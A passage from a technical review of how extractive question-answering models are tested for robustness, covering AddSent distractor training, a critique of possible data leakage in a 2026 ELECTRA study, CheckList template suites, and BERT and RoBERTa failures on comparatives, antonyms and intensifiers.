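| Distractor added, sentence with the answer removed | 77.75 | 70.91 |

The model trained with one distractor at a random place also did well with two, whereas Marcus's model, which always saw its distractor at the end, did poorly when a second was added. In the last row, where the sentence with the answer is removed and the model should abstain, the first model's score fell by 6.8 points. It should have risen if the model had learned why a distractor fails to answer the question. The model may have learned to prefer the genuine sentence when both are present without learning to reject the distractor when it appears alone.

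Maharana and Bansal then trained on an equal mix of six kinds of edit, including paraphrases and passages with the answer removed. The score on the removed-answer test rose to 91.41, but the score on unedited questions fell from 81.17 to 78.83. With this mix, too, the model did worse with one distractor (68.00) than with two (79.44). Without any of this training, it had scored 65.50 with one and 45.31 with two. As in Marcus's experiment, the model may have learned to use a group of similar sentences as a cue.

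To avoid the loss on unedited questions, they used a program to search for the best mix of edits. It proposes a probability for each edit, trains a model on the resulting data, measures F1 on ordinary development questions and uses the score to choose the next set of probabilities. Models trained with the mixes from two versions of the search scored 81.63 and 81.71 on those questions. On separate test questions, they scored 81.06 and 80.88, against 80.64 for the model trained without edits. Distractor training therefore need not reduce ordinary accuracy, though the improvement is less than half a point.

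### The 2026 ELECTRA study

In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported much higher scores. Their main recipe trains ELECTRA on a mix of 80% ordinary SQuAD examples and 20% AddSent examples. Part of the result comes from the encoder, since ELECTRA handles AddSent considerably better than RoBERTa even when both train only on SQuAD, according to *Models in the Loop* (2021). The gains from the mix were nevertheless large:

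| ELECTRA-base (exact match) | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| 80/20 mix | 89.97 | 88.43 |
| 80/20 mix, negation-aware training | 90.07 | 88.93 |
| 80/20 mix, entity-aware contrastive training | 90.73 | 89.89 |

Entity-aware contrastive training targets mistakes such as choosing the wrong person or date. Software tags the names, dates and places in the passage, and up to five of the same type as the right answer become its rivals. An extra loss term then compares the span scores:

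L = −log [exp(S_correct) / (exp(S_correct) + Σₖ exp(S_rival k))]

Each S is a span's total score. In the earlier example, "Anna Berg" scored 8.0 and "Tom" 6.5, which gives a loss of 0.20. If "Tom" also scored 8.0, the loss would be 0.69. Training lowers this loss by widening the gap between the two scores. This term counts for half of the total loss, and the ordinary loss for the start and end positions makes up the other half.

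Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh say the result closed 94.9% of the gap between scores on SQuAD and AddSent, reducing it from 16.56 points to 0.84. That claim holds only if the test questions were not in the model's training data.

#### Where the training examples came from

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh mention 1,779 AddSent training examples but do not say how they separated them from the test set. AddSent has no official training set. The *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'*, which describes the public release on Hugging Face, lists a single "validation" split of 3,560 rows, all built from SQuAD's development set.

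The study probably trained on one half of the release's 3,560 rows and tested on the other, judging by its reported scores. All fourteen AddSent scores for models that trained on distractors correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780, which is half of 3,560. For example, 88.43% is 1,574 correct answers and 89.89% is 1,600. A random score with two decimals would correspond to a whole number less than one time in five.

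The release can contain several rows for the same question, with the same right answer but different distractors. If a question has four rows and the researchers assigned rows to the two halves at random, each row in the test half has a seven in eight chance of having at least one of the other three in the training half, where the model could have memorised the answer. Keeping all the rows for a passage in the same half would prevent this. The exact half suggests that the researchers divided the data by row count, although most passages could still have stayed together if they split the file in order.

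The scores before and after training may also come from different sets of questions. ELECTRA-base's baseline score of 68.90% does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,780 rows, but it does match one out of 3,560.

The training data also overlaps with the SQuAD development set, on which the study measured ordinary accuracy. Jia and Liang's sample covers 1,000 of the set's 10,570 questions, so even memorizing those 1,000 perfectly would add only about 1.4 points. ELECTRA-base gained 4.5 points from the 80/20 mix, whereas distractor training slightly lowered ordinary accuracy in the 2017 and 2018 experiments.

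The number of clean training examples raises the same concern. At one point the study gives it as 10,570, which Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* lists as the size of the validation set, against 87,599 for the training set. If the clean examples came from the validation set, the SQuAD test reused training questions. But the match may come from a reporting error, because elsewhere the study gives 10,570 as the size of the whole mix. Overlap is also less likely in ELECTRA-small's run with the 80/20 mix, because its SQuAD score fell from 78.16 to 62.85, which would be odd if it had trained on the test questions.

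#### The small model and the error counts

ELECTRA-small did best on AddSent when trained on an 80/20 mix of SQuAD and AddSent examples, scoring 66.57. With a 50/50 mix it fell to 45.62, below its baseline of 53.99. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) attribute the drop to the small model's limited capacity. But Marcus trained the same model on 64,280 passages that all contained distractors, and it still reached 84.2 F1 on the format it had trained on. If Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh used the same 1,779 AddSent examples in both mixes, the 50/50 mix contained only 1,779 SQuAD examples, compared with about 7,100 in the 80/20 mix. A shortage of data could then explain the drop.

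The study's error counts don't match its baseline either. The stated baseline for ELECTRA-small is 53.99%, but one table gives 1,471 correct answers out of 3,560, or 41.3%, which leaves the 2,089 errors that the study analyses. Another table, which covers 3,194 questions, implies 53.7%. Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, measured 53.74% for the same model on AddSent, so the stated baseline is plausible, and the 2,089 errors probably come from a different run or stricter scoring.

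That list is the basis for the claim that negation is the model's largest weakness. The study finds "negation confusion" in 845 of the 2,089 errors, or 40.4%, but this share does not show how often the model fails when negation is present. If 40% of all test passages contained words such as "not", about 40% of the errors would contain them even if negation had no effect. None of AddSent's own steps inserts a negation.

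The training results give little support to the idea that negation is the main cause. Negation-aware training gives examples with negation three times the weight in the loss and adds new ones, but it improved the AddSent score by only 0.50 points. That is nine more correct answers on 1,780 rows, compared with 26 more from entity-aware training. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh suggest that the 80/20 mix had already fixed most negation errors. They also acknowledge that they could train each configuration only a few times, and a difference of nine answers could easily be chance.

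#### The missing change of format

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh varied the training distractors by adding 715 examples of four other kinds, such as hedged statements and misleading numbers, to the AddSent examples. ELECTRA-base's AddSent score then fell from 88.43 to 86.12. Wang and Bansal's model had similarly lost 2.6 points on the original format when trained with AddSentDiverse. Such a drop would be expected if part of the higher score came from recognising AddSent's format, although the new examples may also have been poor.

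BiDAF's score of 70.4 looked like a solution until Jia and Liang moved the distractor and changed the names. The study whose model scored 89.89 reports no test with the distractor at the start or with new fake answers, and nobody else has yet reported one for that model. The study leaves AddOneSent and other datasets to future work, but AddOneSent would not show whether the model can handle these changes, because it puts the same kind of sentence in the same place.

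## Building a test suite from templates: CheckList

An AddSent distractor can differ from the question in a name, an antonym and a number at once. If a model takes its answer from the distractor, we can't tell which difference it missed. CheckList, a method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests one ability at a time on very simple text.

Benchmark examples that contain a word are not enough to test whether a model handles that word correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT model that labels sentiment as positive or negative. It was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of simple cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Many of the benchmark sentences probably contain other words that give away the right label.

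### Capabilities and test types

The tester makes a grid with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test, then tries to fill each cell with tests. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary (which includes comparatives), taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

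| Test type | What the tester writes | When the model fails | Example for a span model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | simple cases with known answers | its answer is wrong | "Anna is taller than Tom." Who is taller? |
| Invariance | an edit that should not matter | its answer changes | a typo in the question |
| Directional expectation | an edit with a known effect | its answer does not change as expected | "taller" becomes "shorter" in the passage |

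Minimum functionality tests are modelled on unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for each part of a program. The other two types compare a model's predictions before and after an edit, so they don't need labelled answers and work on any real text. But a model passes an invariance test even if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

Directional tests are especially useful for models that output a score. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment score more positive. Google's commercial model failed 34.6% of these cases, even though the test ignored increases of up to 0.1. Of the 18 tests Ribeiro and colleagues present for span models, 16 are minimum functionality tests, two are invariance tests and none are directional.

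All three types of test need only the model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can use them on a commercial model without knowing its design or training data.

### Templates and word lists

A template is a sentence with slots, and the software fills the slots with every combination of words from the tester's lists. *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the documentation for the released code, uses a template for sentences such as "Mary is a doctor from Afghanistan", with slots for the name, profession and country. The software comes with lists of names, cities, countries, nationalities and religions. The names come from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, so they over-represent people who have Wikipedia articles.

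For other slots, the tester can leave a blank and have a masked language model suggest words to fill it. Such models are trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, and CheckList uses RoBERTa for English. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive and negative lists, because a word can fit the sentence but have the wrong meaning. For example, the first five replacements suggested for "good" in "This is a good movie" are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult", and only "great" would be safe in a synonym test.

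The tester then states the expected answer, runs the model and counts the failures. The expectation can be a fixed answer or a small function that returns pass or fail. The choice affects the result for span models because they can find the right person but misplace the boundaries of the answer. In one published failure, the right answer was "Abigail" and the model returned "Abigail were journalists, but there was a change in Abigail". A tester who only wants to know whether the model chose the right person could write a function that accepts any span naming only that person.

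### A small suite for comparatives

Here is a minimum functionality test built this way, with invented word lists:

- **Names:** Anna, Tom, Nadia, Felix, Lena, Ivo, Omar, Ruth, Clara, Hugo
- **Adjective pairs:** taller/shorter, older/younger, faster/slower, stronger/weaker, richer/poorer
- **Passage:** "{first name} is {comparative} than {second name}."
- **Question 1:** "Who is {comparative}?" The answer is the first name.
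- **Question 2:** "Who is {opposite comparative}?" The answer is the second name.

Ten names give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, once we leave out sentences that compare a person with themselves. Any of the ten comparatives can appear in the passage, so the template produces 90 × 10 = 900 cases with 1,800 questions. Two of the cases are:

| Passage | Who is taller? | Who is shorter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is taller than Tom. | Anna | Tom |
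| Tom is shorter than Anna. | Anna | Tom |

The two passages state the same fact with the names in opposite order. A model that always returns the first name therefore gets exactly one of the two questions right.

A model could still pass all 900 cases without knowing what "taller" or "shorter" means. It would only need to return the name that appears first in the passage if the question repeats the passage's comparative, and the other name if it doesn't. A second template, "Compared with {second name}, {first name} is {comparative}", reverses the order of the names so that this rule fails. For "Compared with Tom, Anna is taller", the rule answers both questions wrongly. Adding this template doubles the suite to 1,800 cases.

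A model needs to understand only the comparative to answer question 1, but it also needs to understand the antonym to answer question 2. Ribeiro and colleagues put antonym questions in a separate test, so that a high failure rate indicates a problem with one particular ability. A tester who combines the two kinds of question, as here, has to record the answers to each separately.

### What a failure rate means

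The software reports the share of test cases that failed, and one case can contain several questions. The rate therefore depends on how the results for those questions combine. Suppose that a single wrong answer is enough to fail the case. A program that chooses between the two names by flipping a coin then fails a case with k questions with probability

1 − 0.5ᵏ

| Strategy | One question | Two questions | Four questions |
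|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Always return the first name | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The figures in the second row hold if the first name is the right answer in half the one-question cases and each longer case includes questions with different answers. Both strategies get half of the individual questions wrong, however many questions a case has. Under this strict rule, a failure rate of 75% on two-question cases is no worse than guessing. A model could reach 100% by giving the same name each time, so that rate doesn't show that it reads every comparison backwards.

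The published results fit the strict rule, though they don't prove that Ribeiro and colleagues used it. Five of the 18 tests for span models have a failure rate of exactly 100%. One of them uses passages such as "Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist, and she is an adviser." If each case asks about both jobs and one wrong answer fails the case, a model that ignores the pronouns and gives the same name for both questions fails every case. If the rate counted questions separately, a 100% rate would require the model to get every question wrong, which is less likely if it merely ignores the pronouns.

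The strict rule also makes it harder to work back from cases to questions. If a model fails 20% of two-question cases, it may have answered one or both questions wrongly in each, so its error rate per question is anywhere from 10% to 20%. Recording both answers is more informative. For "Anna is taller than Tom", a model that always picks one of the two names has four possible results:

| Who is taller? | Who is shorter? | Result | Likely explanation |
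|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Tom | pass | correct reading, or a shortcut that fits |
| Anna | Anna | fail | the comparative in the question had no effect |
| Tom | Tom | fail | the comparative in the question had no effect |
| Tom | Anna | fail | the comparison is reversed |

A model that chose each answer by coin flip would produce each row a quarter of the time. If nearly all of a model's failures are in the two middle rows, the model is overstable.

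### How much 500 cases can tell us

Suppose a tester with longer word lists draws 500 cases at random and a model fails 100 of them, or 20%. If the cases are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 500) = 0.20 ± 0.035

or about 16.5% to 23.5%. The size of 500 is only an example. Ribeiro and colleagues report a failure rate of 67.3% on one of their tests for span models, and no whole number of failures out of 500 rounds to that.

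However, cases from one template are not independent, because they share a sentence structure and many share an adjective. Suppose the 500 cases use ten comparatives, 50 cases each, and the model fails every case with "weaker" or "poorer" and passes all the others. The failure rate is still 20%, but changing the names made no difference, so there are effectively only ten observations, two of them failures. If we treat the ten words as a random sample of comparatives, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3% to 56%.

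Most real tests fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of cases, m is the number in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With n = 500, m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is about 46, and the interval widens to roughly 8% to 32%. Adding more names to the list barely helps. More adjectives would help, and so would more templates, because even a perfect estimate for one sentence pattern says little about others.

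Ribeiro and colleagues provide an example of how strongly the filled-in words can matter. They gave BERT-large, fine-tuned on SQuAD, passages of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor:

| Profession | Man is the wrong answer | Woman is the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% failed | 3.2% failed |
| Secretary | 4.0% failed | 60.5% failed |

All four cells use the same template. If the suite had included only questions about doctors and always named the man first, the model would have seemed unable to handle negation at all, while naming the woman first would have made it seem almost perfect at it. An even mix would give a failure rate of about 46%, which describes neither group and hides the gender stereotype underlying the errors.

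Even a model that passes all 500 cases could have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6%, assuming the cases are independent. That limit applies only to the kind of text the templates produce. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that a model that passes their fairness tests may still be unfair, just not unfair enough to fail on such simple sentences.

### Does the method help people find faults?

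To find out whether CheckList helps testers, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with at least intermediate experience in natural language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each spent two hours testing a BERT model that decides whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. One group worked unaided, a second received short descriptions of the capabilities, and a third also received the template and word-suggestion tools. All three groups wrote only minimum functionality tests.

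| Average per participant | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A serious bug is one that the participant rated at least 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 means the bug is worth investigating and fixing. Participants rated the bugs they found themselves, which could have inflated the counts, but a rater who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical totals.

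Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities, which raised the average number of serious bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates added only 0.7 more, and with six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The unaided participants mostly tested vocabulary, taxonomy and robustness, and the list gave the other groups more things to try.

The templates produced about 40 times as many cases per test as the capability descriptions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people without templates often missed bugs because their examples were too similar, even when they were testing the right capability. A participant who writes five negation sentences may happen to choose five that the model gets right.

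None of the participants tested a span model. Writing tests for one may take longer, since each case needs a passage, a question and an answer instead of two questions and a yes-or-no label.

CheckList also found faults in a model that professionals had already tested thoroughly. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20 and discovered many bugs it had not known about. The exercise had no comparison group, so the team might have found some of these bugs in five hours of ordinary testing.

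### Running the suite on other models

The released code includes the full set of SQuAD tests and BERT-large's answers to them. To test another span model, a user runs it on the supplied passages and questions and saves one predicted span per line. The software then produces a table of failure rates.

Other researchers have built the tests into a website where users can examine public models without writing code. *UKP-SQUARE* (2022) describes this question-answering platform, which displays the cases a model fails and marks in colour the words an edit replaced. Fang, Puerto and Gurevych (2023), in *UKP-SQuARE*, use the platform for teaching. In their demonstration, a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 did worse than a RoBERTa model on coreference, negation and robustness. They suggest that students train their own model, upload it and analyse its errors with CheckList.

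Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 can also fail by abstaining. A model that returns no answer to "Who is shorter?" fails the case without choosing the wrong person. A tester who compares it with a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 should count abstentions separately, because the 1.1 model must always return a span and can get some of the same questions right by guessing.

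## Comparatives, antonyms and intensifiers in template tests

In four of the CheckList tests for span models, the question is which of two people has more or less of some quality. The passages are one or two short sentences that name both people, so a model can't find the answer just by looking for a person's name. The answer depends on words such as "less", "taller" and "extremely". When Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on BERT-large, which scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, its failure rates ranged from 20% to 100%.

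A year later, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, ran the CheckList suite on RoBERTa-large models trained in four ways. Some of the failures almost disappeared, but others remained after training on more than a million extra questions.

### Four training sets, six runs each

Bartolo and colleagues wanted to know whether machine-written questions can make a span model harder to fool. They started from AdversarialQA, a set of span questions that crowdworkers wrote in order to fool a model that answered them live. It supplied 30,000 training questions, all on SQuAD passages. Such questions are expensive to collect, so the researchers built a program to write more:

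1. The program takes a passage from Wikipedia.
2. A classifier marks the spans that look like possible answers.
3. BART-large, a model that generates text, writes a question for each span. It learned to do this from SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions.
4. Six span models answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps the question as it is. If fewer do, but at least two agree with each other, their answer becomes the new label. Otherwise the program drops the question.

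They then trained RoBERTa-large on four sets of data:

| Name used here | Training data |
|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 87,599 SQuAD questions |
| With AdversarialQA | SQuAD and the 30,000 AdversarialQA questions |
| With synthetic | 314,811 machine-written questions on SQuAD passages, then SQuAD and AdversarialQA |
| With more synthetic | the same, plus 1.5 million machine-written questions on other Wikipedia passages |

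They trained each version six times from different random starting points. The standard deviation over the six runs measures how much a result depends on the starting point.

The extra data did make the models harder to fool. In a live trial, crowdworkers wrote questions for one of the four models without knowing which. On average, they fooled the SQuAD-only model with 20.7% of their questions. The rate was 17.6% for the model with AdversarialQA, 8.8% for the model with synthetic data and 12.3% for the one with more synthetic data.

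The CheckList results were much less even. The table gives failure rates in percent, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Test | BERT-large, SQuAD only | RoBERTa-large, SQuAD only | With AdversarialQA | With synthetic | With more synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "younger": who is less young? | 20.0 | 19.1 (8.2) | 4.6 (4.6) | 6.7 (5.3) | 2.5 (1.7) |
| "shorter": who is taller? | 67.3 | 17.0 (10.6) | 3.4 (3.6) | 0.7 (0.9) | 2.2 (1.8) |
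| "more optimistic": who is more pessimistic? | 100.0 | 99.7 (0.6) | 72.8 (8.4) | 81.6 (6.6) | 93.4 (5.4) |
| "extremely worried": who is least worried? | 91.3 | 70.8 (13.2) | 72.6 (16.0) | 78.4 (15.3) | 79.8 (14.3) |

The BERT figures have no standard deviation because they come from a single model. Bartolo and colleagues also trained ELECTRA-large on two of these data sets. It beat RoBERTa on AdversarialQA, but they report CheckList results only for RoBERTa.

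### "Who is less young?"

In the simplest test, one passage is "Victoria is younger than Dylan" and the question is "Who is less young?". The model has to connect "younger" with "young" and reverse the comparison because of "less". BERT answered "Victoria" instead of "Dylan".

A crude matching rule would produce this error. Suppose a model finds the word in the passage that best matches the question and returns the person that word describes. The best match for "young" is "younger", which describes Victoria, so the model answers "Victoria" whether the question asks who is more young or less young. The rule requires some grammar, because one word separates "younger" from each name and distance alone can't decide between them.

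A model that followed this rule would get every "less" question wrong. It would fail half the cases if the test had equal numbers of "more" and "less" questions and counted each question as a case, and all of them if each case contained both. BERT and the SQuAD-only RoBERTa failed about 20% of cases, so they usually reacted to "less".

Adding AdversarialQA to the training data lowered RoBERTa's failure rate from 19.1% to 4.6%. The rate averaged 2.5% with the most synthetic data, but this two-point difference means little because the AdversarialQA runs had a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

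### "Who is taller?"

In the next test, the reversal comes from an antonym. The passage is "Jacob is shorter than Kimberly", and the question is "Who is taller?" To answer "Kimberly", a model must treat "taller" as the opposite of "shorter" and swap the two people when it replaces one word with the other.

The question shares no useful word with the passage. A matching rule can still give the wrong answer if the encoder represents "taller" and "shorter" as nearly the same, because "shorter" is then the best match and the rule returns Jacob. The right answer in this test is always the second name, so the rule would fail every case.

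BERT failed 67.3% of the antonym cases, more than the 50% expected from choosing between the two names at random. The matching rule therefore describes many of its answers, but not the third that were correct. BERT failed only 20% of the "less young" cases, so it could often reverse a comparison when the question contained "less", but much less often when it had to know an antonym.

RoBERTa did far better on antonyms with the same kind of training, even though its SQuAD score was lower. Its failure rate averaged 17.0%, and BERT's is almost five standard deviations above that, so an unlucky run is a poor explanation for the gap. In Bartolo and colleagues' evaluation, the RoBERTa version trained only on SQuAD averaged 90.4 F1 on the SQuAD development questions, nearly three points below the score reported for BERT.

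RoBERTa's failure rate fell to 3.4% with AdversarialQA and was 0.7% with synthetic data. These rates don't show that the problem is solved, because a model could also reach them by taking a shortcut and returning the second name whenever the question's comparative isn't in the passage. Such a model would also answer "Who is richer?" with "Kimberly", although nothing in the passage is about money.

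### Two reversals that cancel

Longer adjectives form their comparatives with "more" and "less", which gives a tester two words to reverse. For the passage "Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor", the CheckList test has four questions. The table compares the right answers with those of three simple rules:

| Who is ...? | Right answer | Ignore the adjective | Ignore "more" and "less" | Swap names if anything is reversed |
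|---|---|---|---|---|
| more optimistic | Jeremy | Jeremy | Jeremy | Jeremy |
| less optimistic | Taylor | Taylor | Jeremy | Taylor |
| more pessimistic | Taylor | Jeremy | Taylor | Taylor |
| less pessimistic | Jeremy | Taylor | Taylor | Taylor |

If the question reverses one of the two words, the answer changes to Taylor. If it reverses both, the answer is Jeremy again. Because the answer depends on both words, a model that attends to only one of them gets two of the four questions right. A model that swaps the names after any reversal gets three right and misses only "less pessimistic".

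BERT failed 100% of the cases and RoBERTa 99.7%. A single wrong answer probably fails the whole case, as on the other CheckList tests with a 100% failure rate. If so, any of the three rules could produce these rates, including the one that answers 75% of the questions correctly.

The published errors only partly show what the models are doing wrong. Told that Jeremy was more optimistic than someone else, BERT answered "Jeremy" when asked who was more pessimistic. Told that Emma is more cautious than Ethan, RoBERTa answered "Emma" when asked who is "more brave". Both errors fit a model that matches "more" with "more" and ignores the adjective, but they also fit one that always returns the first name. They don't fit a model that switches to the other name whenever the question replaces a word with its opposite.

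AdversarialQA reduced the failure rate to 72.8%, so the models answered all four questions correctly in 27% of cases, compared with 6% for coin flips. But the models with more synthetic data failed 93.4% of cases, about the same as coin flips.

Each case has four questions, compared with the one in the "taller" test, which makes this test harsher but explains only part of the difference. If the model with AdversarialQA made independent errors on 3.4% of these questions, its error rate on the "taller" test, it would fail 1 − 0.966⁴, or 13%, of the cases, far below the observed 72.8%.

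Some of the remaining difference may come from the word list. Being taller rules out being shorter, but the more cautious of two people can also be the braver one. RoBERTa did not infer from Emma being more cautious that Ethan is braver, and many readers would reject that inference too. But BERT also failed every case with "optimistic" and "pessimistic", which are much better opposites.

Ribeiro and colleagues found the same difficulty in another task that does not combine questions in this way. They tested whether BERT-base and RoBERTa-base could tell if two Quora questions ask the same thing:

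| Pair of questions: how can I become ... | Same meaning? | BERT-base failed | RoBERTa-base failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a biased person / a person who is not biased | no | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| a positive person / a person who is not negative | yes | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| more optimistic / less pessimistic | yes | 69.4% | 100.0% |

RoBERTa handled a single reversal perfectly but nearly always missed that two reversals cancel. The last rule in the earlier table, which treats any reversal as a change of meaning, behaves the same way. Part of the effect may come from a general tendency to call questions different when their wording differs, because RoBERTa also failed 39.2% of the pairs with simple synonyms, such as "more vocal" and "more outspoken". That tendency is too weak to explain failure rates of 89% and 100%.

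### "Most", "least" and degree words

The intensifier test replaces the explicit comparison with two statements, for example that Anna is worried about a project and that Matthew is extremely worried about it. When asked who is least worried, the model should answer "Anna". Other cases use a reducer such as "somewhat" or "kinda" to describe the person who has less of the quality.

To answer, a model must work out how the degree word changes the adjective, compare the result with the plain adjective in the other sentence, and then pick the end of the scale that "most" or "least" refers to.

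Matching words is no help, because both sentences contain "worried about the project". Any systematic error must come from something else, and the two published failures give some hints:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is worried | Matthew is extremely worried | least worried? | Anna | Matthew (BERT) |
| Timothy is a little ambitious | Melissa is ambitious | least ambitious? | Timothy | Melissa (RoBERTa) |

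A preference for the sentence with the degree word doesn't explain the second error, because that sentence is about Timothy, the correct answer. Both errors could come from a model that ignores "least" and returns the person with more of the quality, or from one that returns the second name. Reversing the order of the sentences would distinguish these explanations. With Matthew first and Anna second, a model that ignores "least" would still answer "Matthew", while a model that returns the second name would answer "Anna", which happens to be correct.

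We can't tell from the failure rates which explanation is right. If each test case contains one question, guessing would fail 50% of cases, so RoBERTa's 70.8% is worse than chance and suggests a systematic error. If each case contains questions about both "most" and "least", and one wrong answer fails the case, guessing would fail 75%, so RoBERTa's rate is no worse than chance.

The difference between the two encoders is also uncertain. BERT's failure rate was 91.3%, about one and a half standard deviations above RoBERTa's average, so a few runs of RoBERTa might have done as badly.

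### Are the intensifier items fair?

Using "least" in a question about only two people adds a second possible cause of failure. Traditional grammar reserves the superlative for three or more, though readers rarely have trouble with the question because it has only one sensible reading. Ribeiro and colleagues include the link between comparatives and superlatives among the abilities they want to test, with the example that if Mary is smarter than John, Mary is "the smartest kid". Asking "Who is less worried?" instead would show how much of the failure rate comes from the superlative.

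The plain adjective is a more serious problem. Like "tired" in the earlier example, "Anna is worried" doesn't rule out extreme worry. Readers can rule it out only by assuming that the writer would have mentioned it. This assumption reflects the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxim that speakers give as much information as the situation requires. Placing two nearly identical sentences side by side strengthens the assumption, because readers look for a reason why only one contains "extremely".

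This inference is less safe for Timothy and Melissa. In everyday English, calling a plan "a little ambitious" is often a polite way of saying that it's too ambitious. A reader who takes it that way might well decide that Timothy is more ambitious than Melissa. Reducers work better with unwelcome qualities, as in "a little tired" or "somewhat worried", because they keep their ordinary meaning there.

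Unlike Jia and Liang, Ribeiro and colleagues report no human scores, so we don't know how many people would miss these items. Few people seem likely to miss the ones with an intensifier. If Matthew is extremely worried, "Matthew" is hard to defend as the answer to who is least worried, because Anna would have to be even more worried. A strict reader could say at most that the passage doesn't settle the question, but a model trained on the first version of SQuAD cannot abstain.

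Giving both people a degree word would remove most of the doubt. In "Anna is slightly worried. Matthew is extremely worried", the reader does not have to guess how strong a plain "worried" is. If a model fails this version as often as the original, the ambiguity of "worried" does not explain its failures.

### What the extra data repaired

Training on AdversarialQA reduced failures by roughly 75% to 80% on the "less young" and "taller" tests. It helped somewhat on the "pessimistic" test and not at all on the intensifier test. The gains most likely came because people trying to fool a model wrote questions that depend on comparison, so the model was trained to interpret comparisons correctly.

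Bartolo and colleagues used BART to generate questions from a passage about the actors who played the Master in the series *Doctor Who*. After training on SQuAD questions, BART generated a question about who portrayed the character in a particular episode. After training on AdversarialQA, it generated one about which of two named actors played him first. The CheckList test on the order of events also requires comparing when two things happened. In one example, the passage says that Taylor became an artist before Christopher did, and the question is who became one last. RoBERTa's failure rate on this test fell from 67.2% to 0.0% after it was trained on AdversarialQA.

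All four training sets consist of questions about Wikipedia passages. Comparisons of which building is older or taller are common in an encyclopaedia, but descriptions of someone as "kinda" worried about a project are rare. The extra 1.5 million questions on the same kind of text may therefore have added few useful examples of degree words. The average failure rate on the intensifier test even rose from 70.8% to 79.8%, but each average is uncertain by five or six points, so the rise could be due to chance.

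Word rarity explains only part of this. "The former" and "the latter" are common in encyclopaedias, yet RoBERTa's failure rate on a test of them started at 93.9% and reached 100% with the most synthetic data. A word can appear in thousands of training passages without affecting the answer to any question about them, so the model can answer those questions without learning what the word does.

The "pessimistic" test is the only one of the four comparison tests on which more data clearly made things worse. The failure rate rose by 20.6 points between the model trained with AdversarialQA and the one trained with the most synthetic data, far more than the variation between runs would explain. The program's labelling method may be one cause, because when two or more of the six span models agree on an answer other than the intended one, their answer can become the label. If those models all tend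 to ignore the adjective, the program would label the question with their mistake and the next model would learn it. Another possible cause is that the complex questions BART generated often failed to match the intended answer, as Bartolo and colleagues found. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but a simple test of the first would be to check the labels of synthetic questions that contain an antonym.

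In the live trial, the model trained with synthetic data was the hardest of the four for crowdworkers to fool, yet it failed 81.6% of the "pessimistic" cases and 78.4% of the intensifier cases. The live trial would not have revealed these failures, because the crowdworkers asked about real Wikipedia passages, which seldom allow questions about who is less pessimistic.

### What encoders know about antonyms

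The gap between BERT and RoBERTa on the "taller" test suggests that part of the problem lies in the encoder, which, like older word vectors, may fail to separate opposites. *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci, 2020) cites earlier work by Talmor and colleagues, who found that BERT and similar models do not clearly distinguish antonyms. Talmor and colleagues also found that RoBERTa could tell from two people's ages which of them was older, while BERT could not, but RoBERTa managed this only for ages within the range it had probably seen in training.

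Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci looked for the same weakness in ordinary questions. They trained span models on CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, and picked out 185 development questions for which the relevant part of the passage contains an antonym of a word in the question:

| Model | F1, all questions | F1, questions with an antonym |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 76.9 | 74.8 |
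| DistilBERT | 66.6 | 71.3 |

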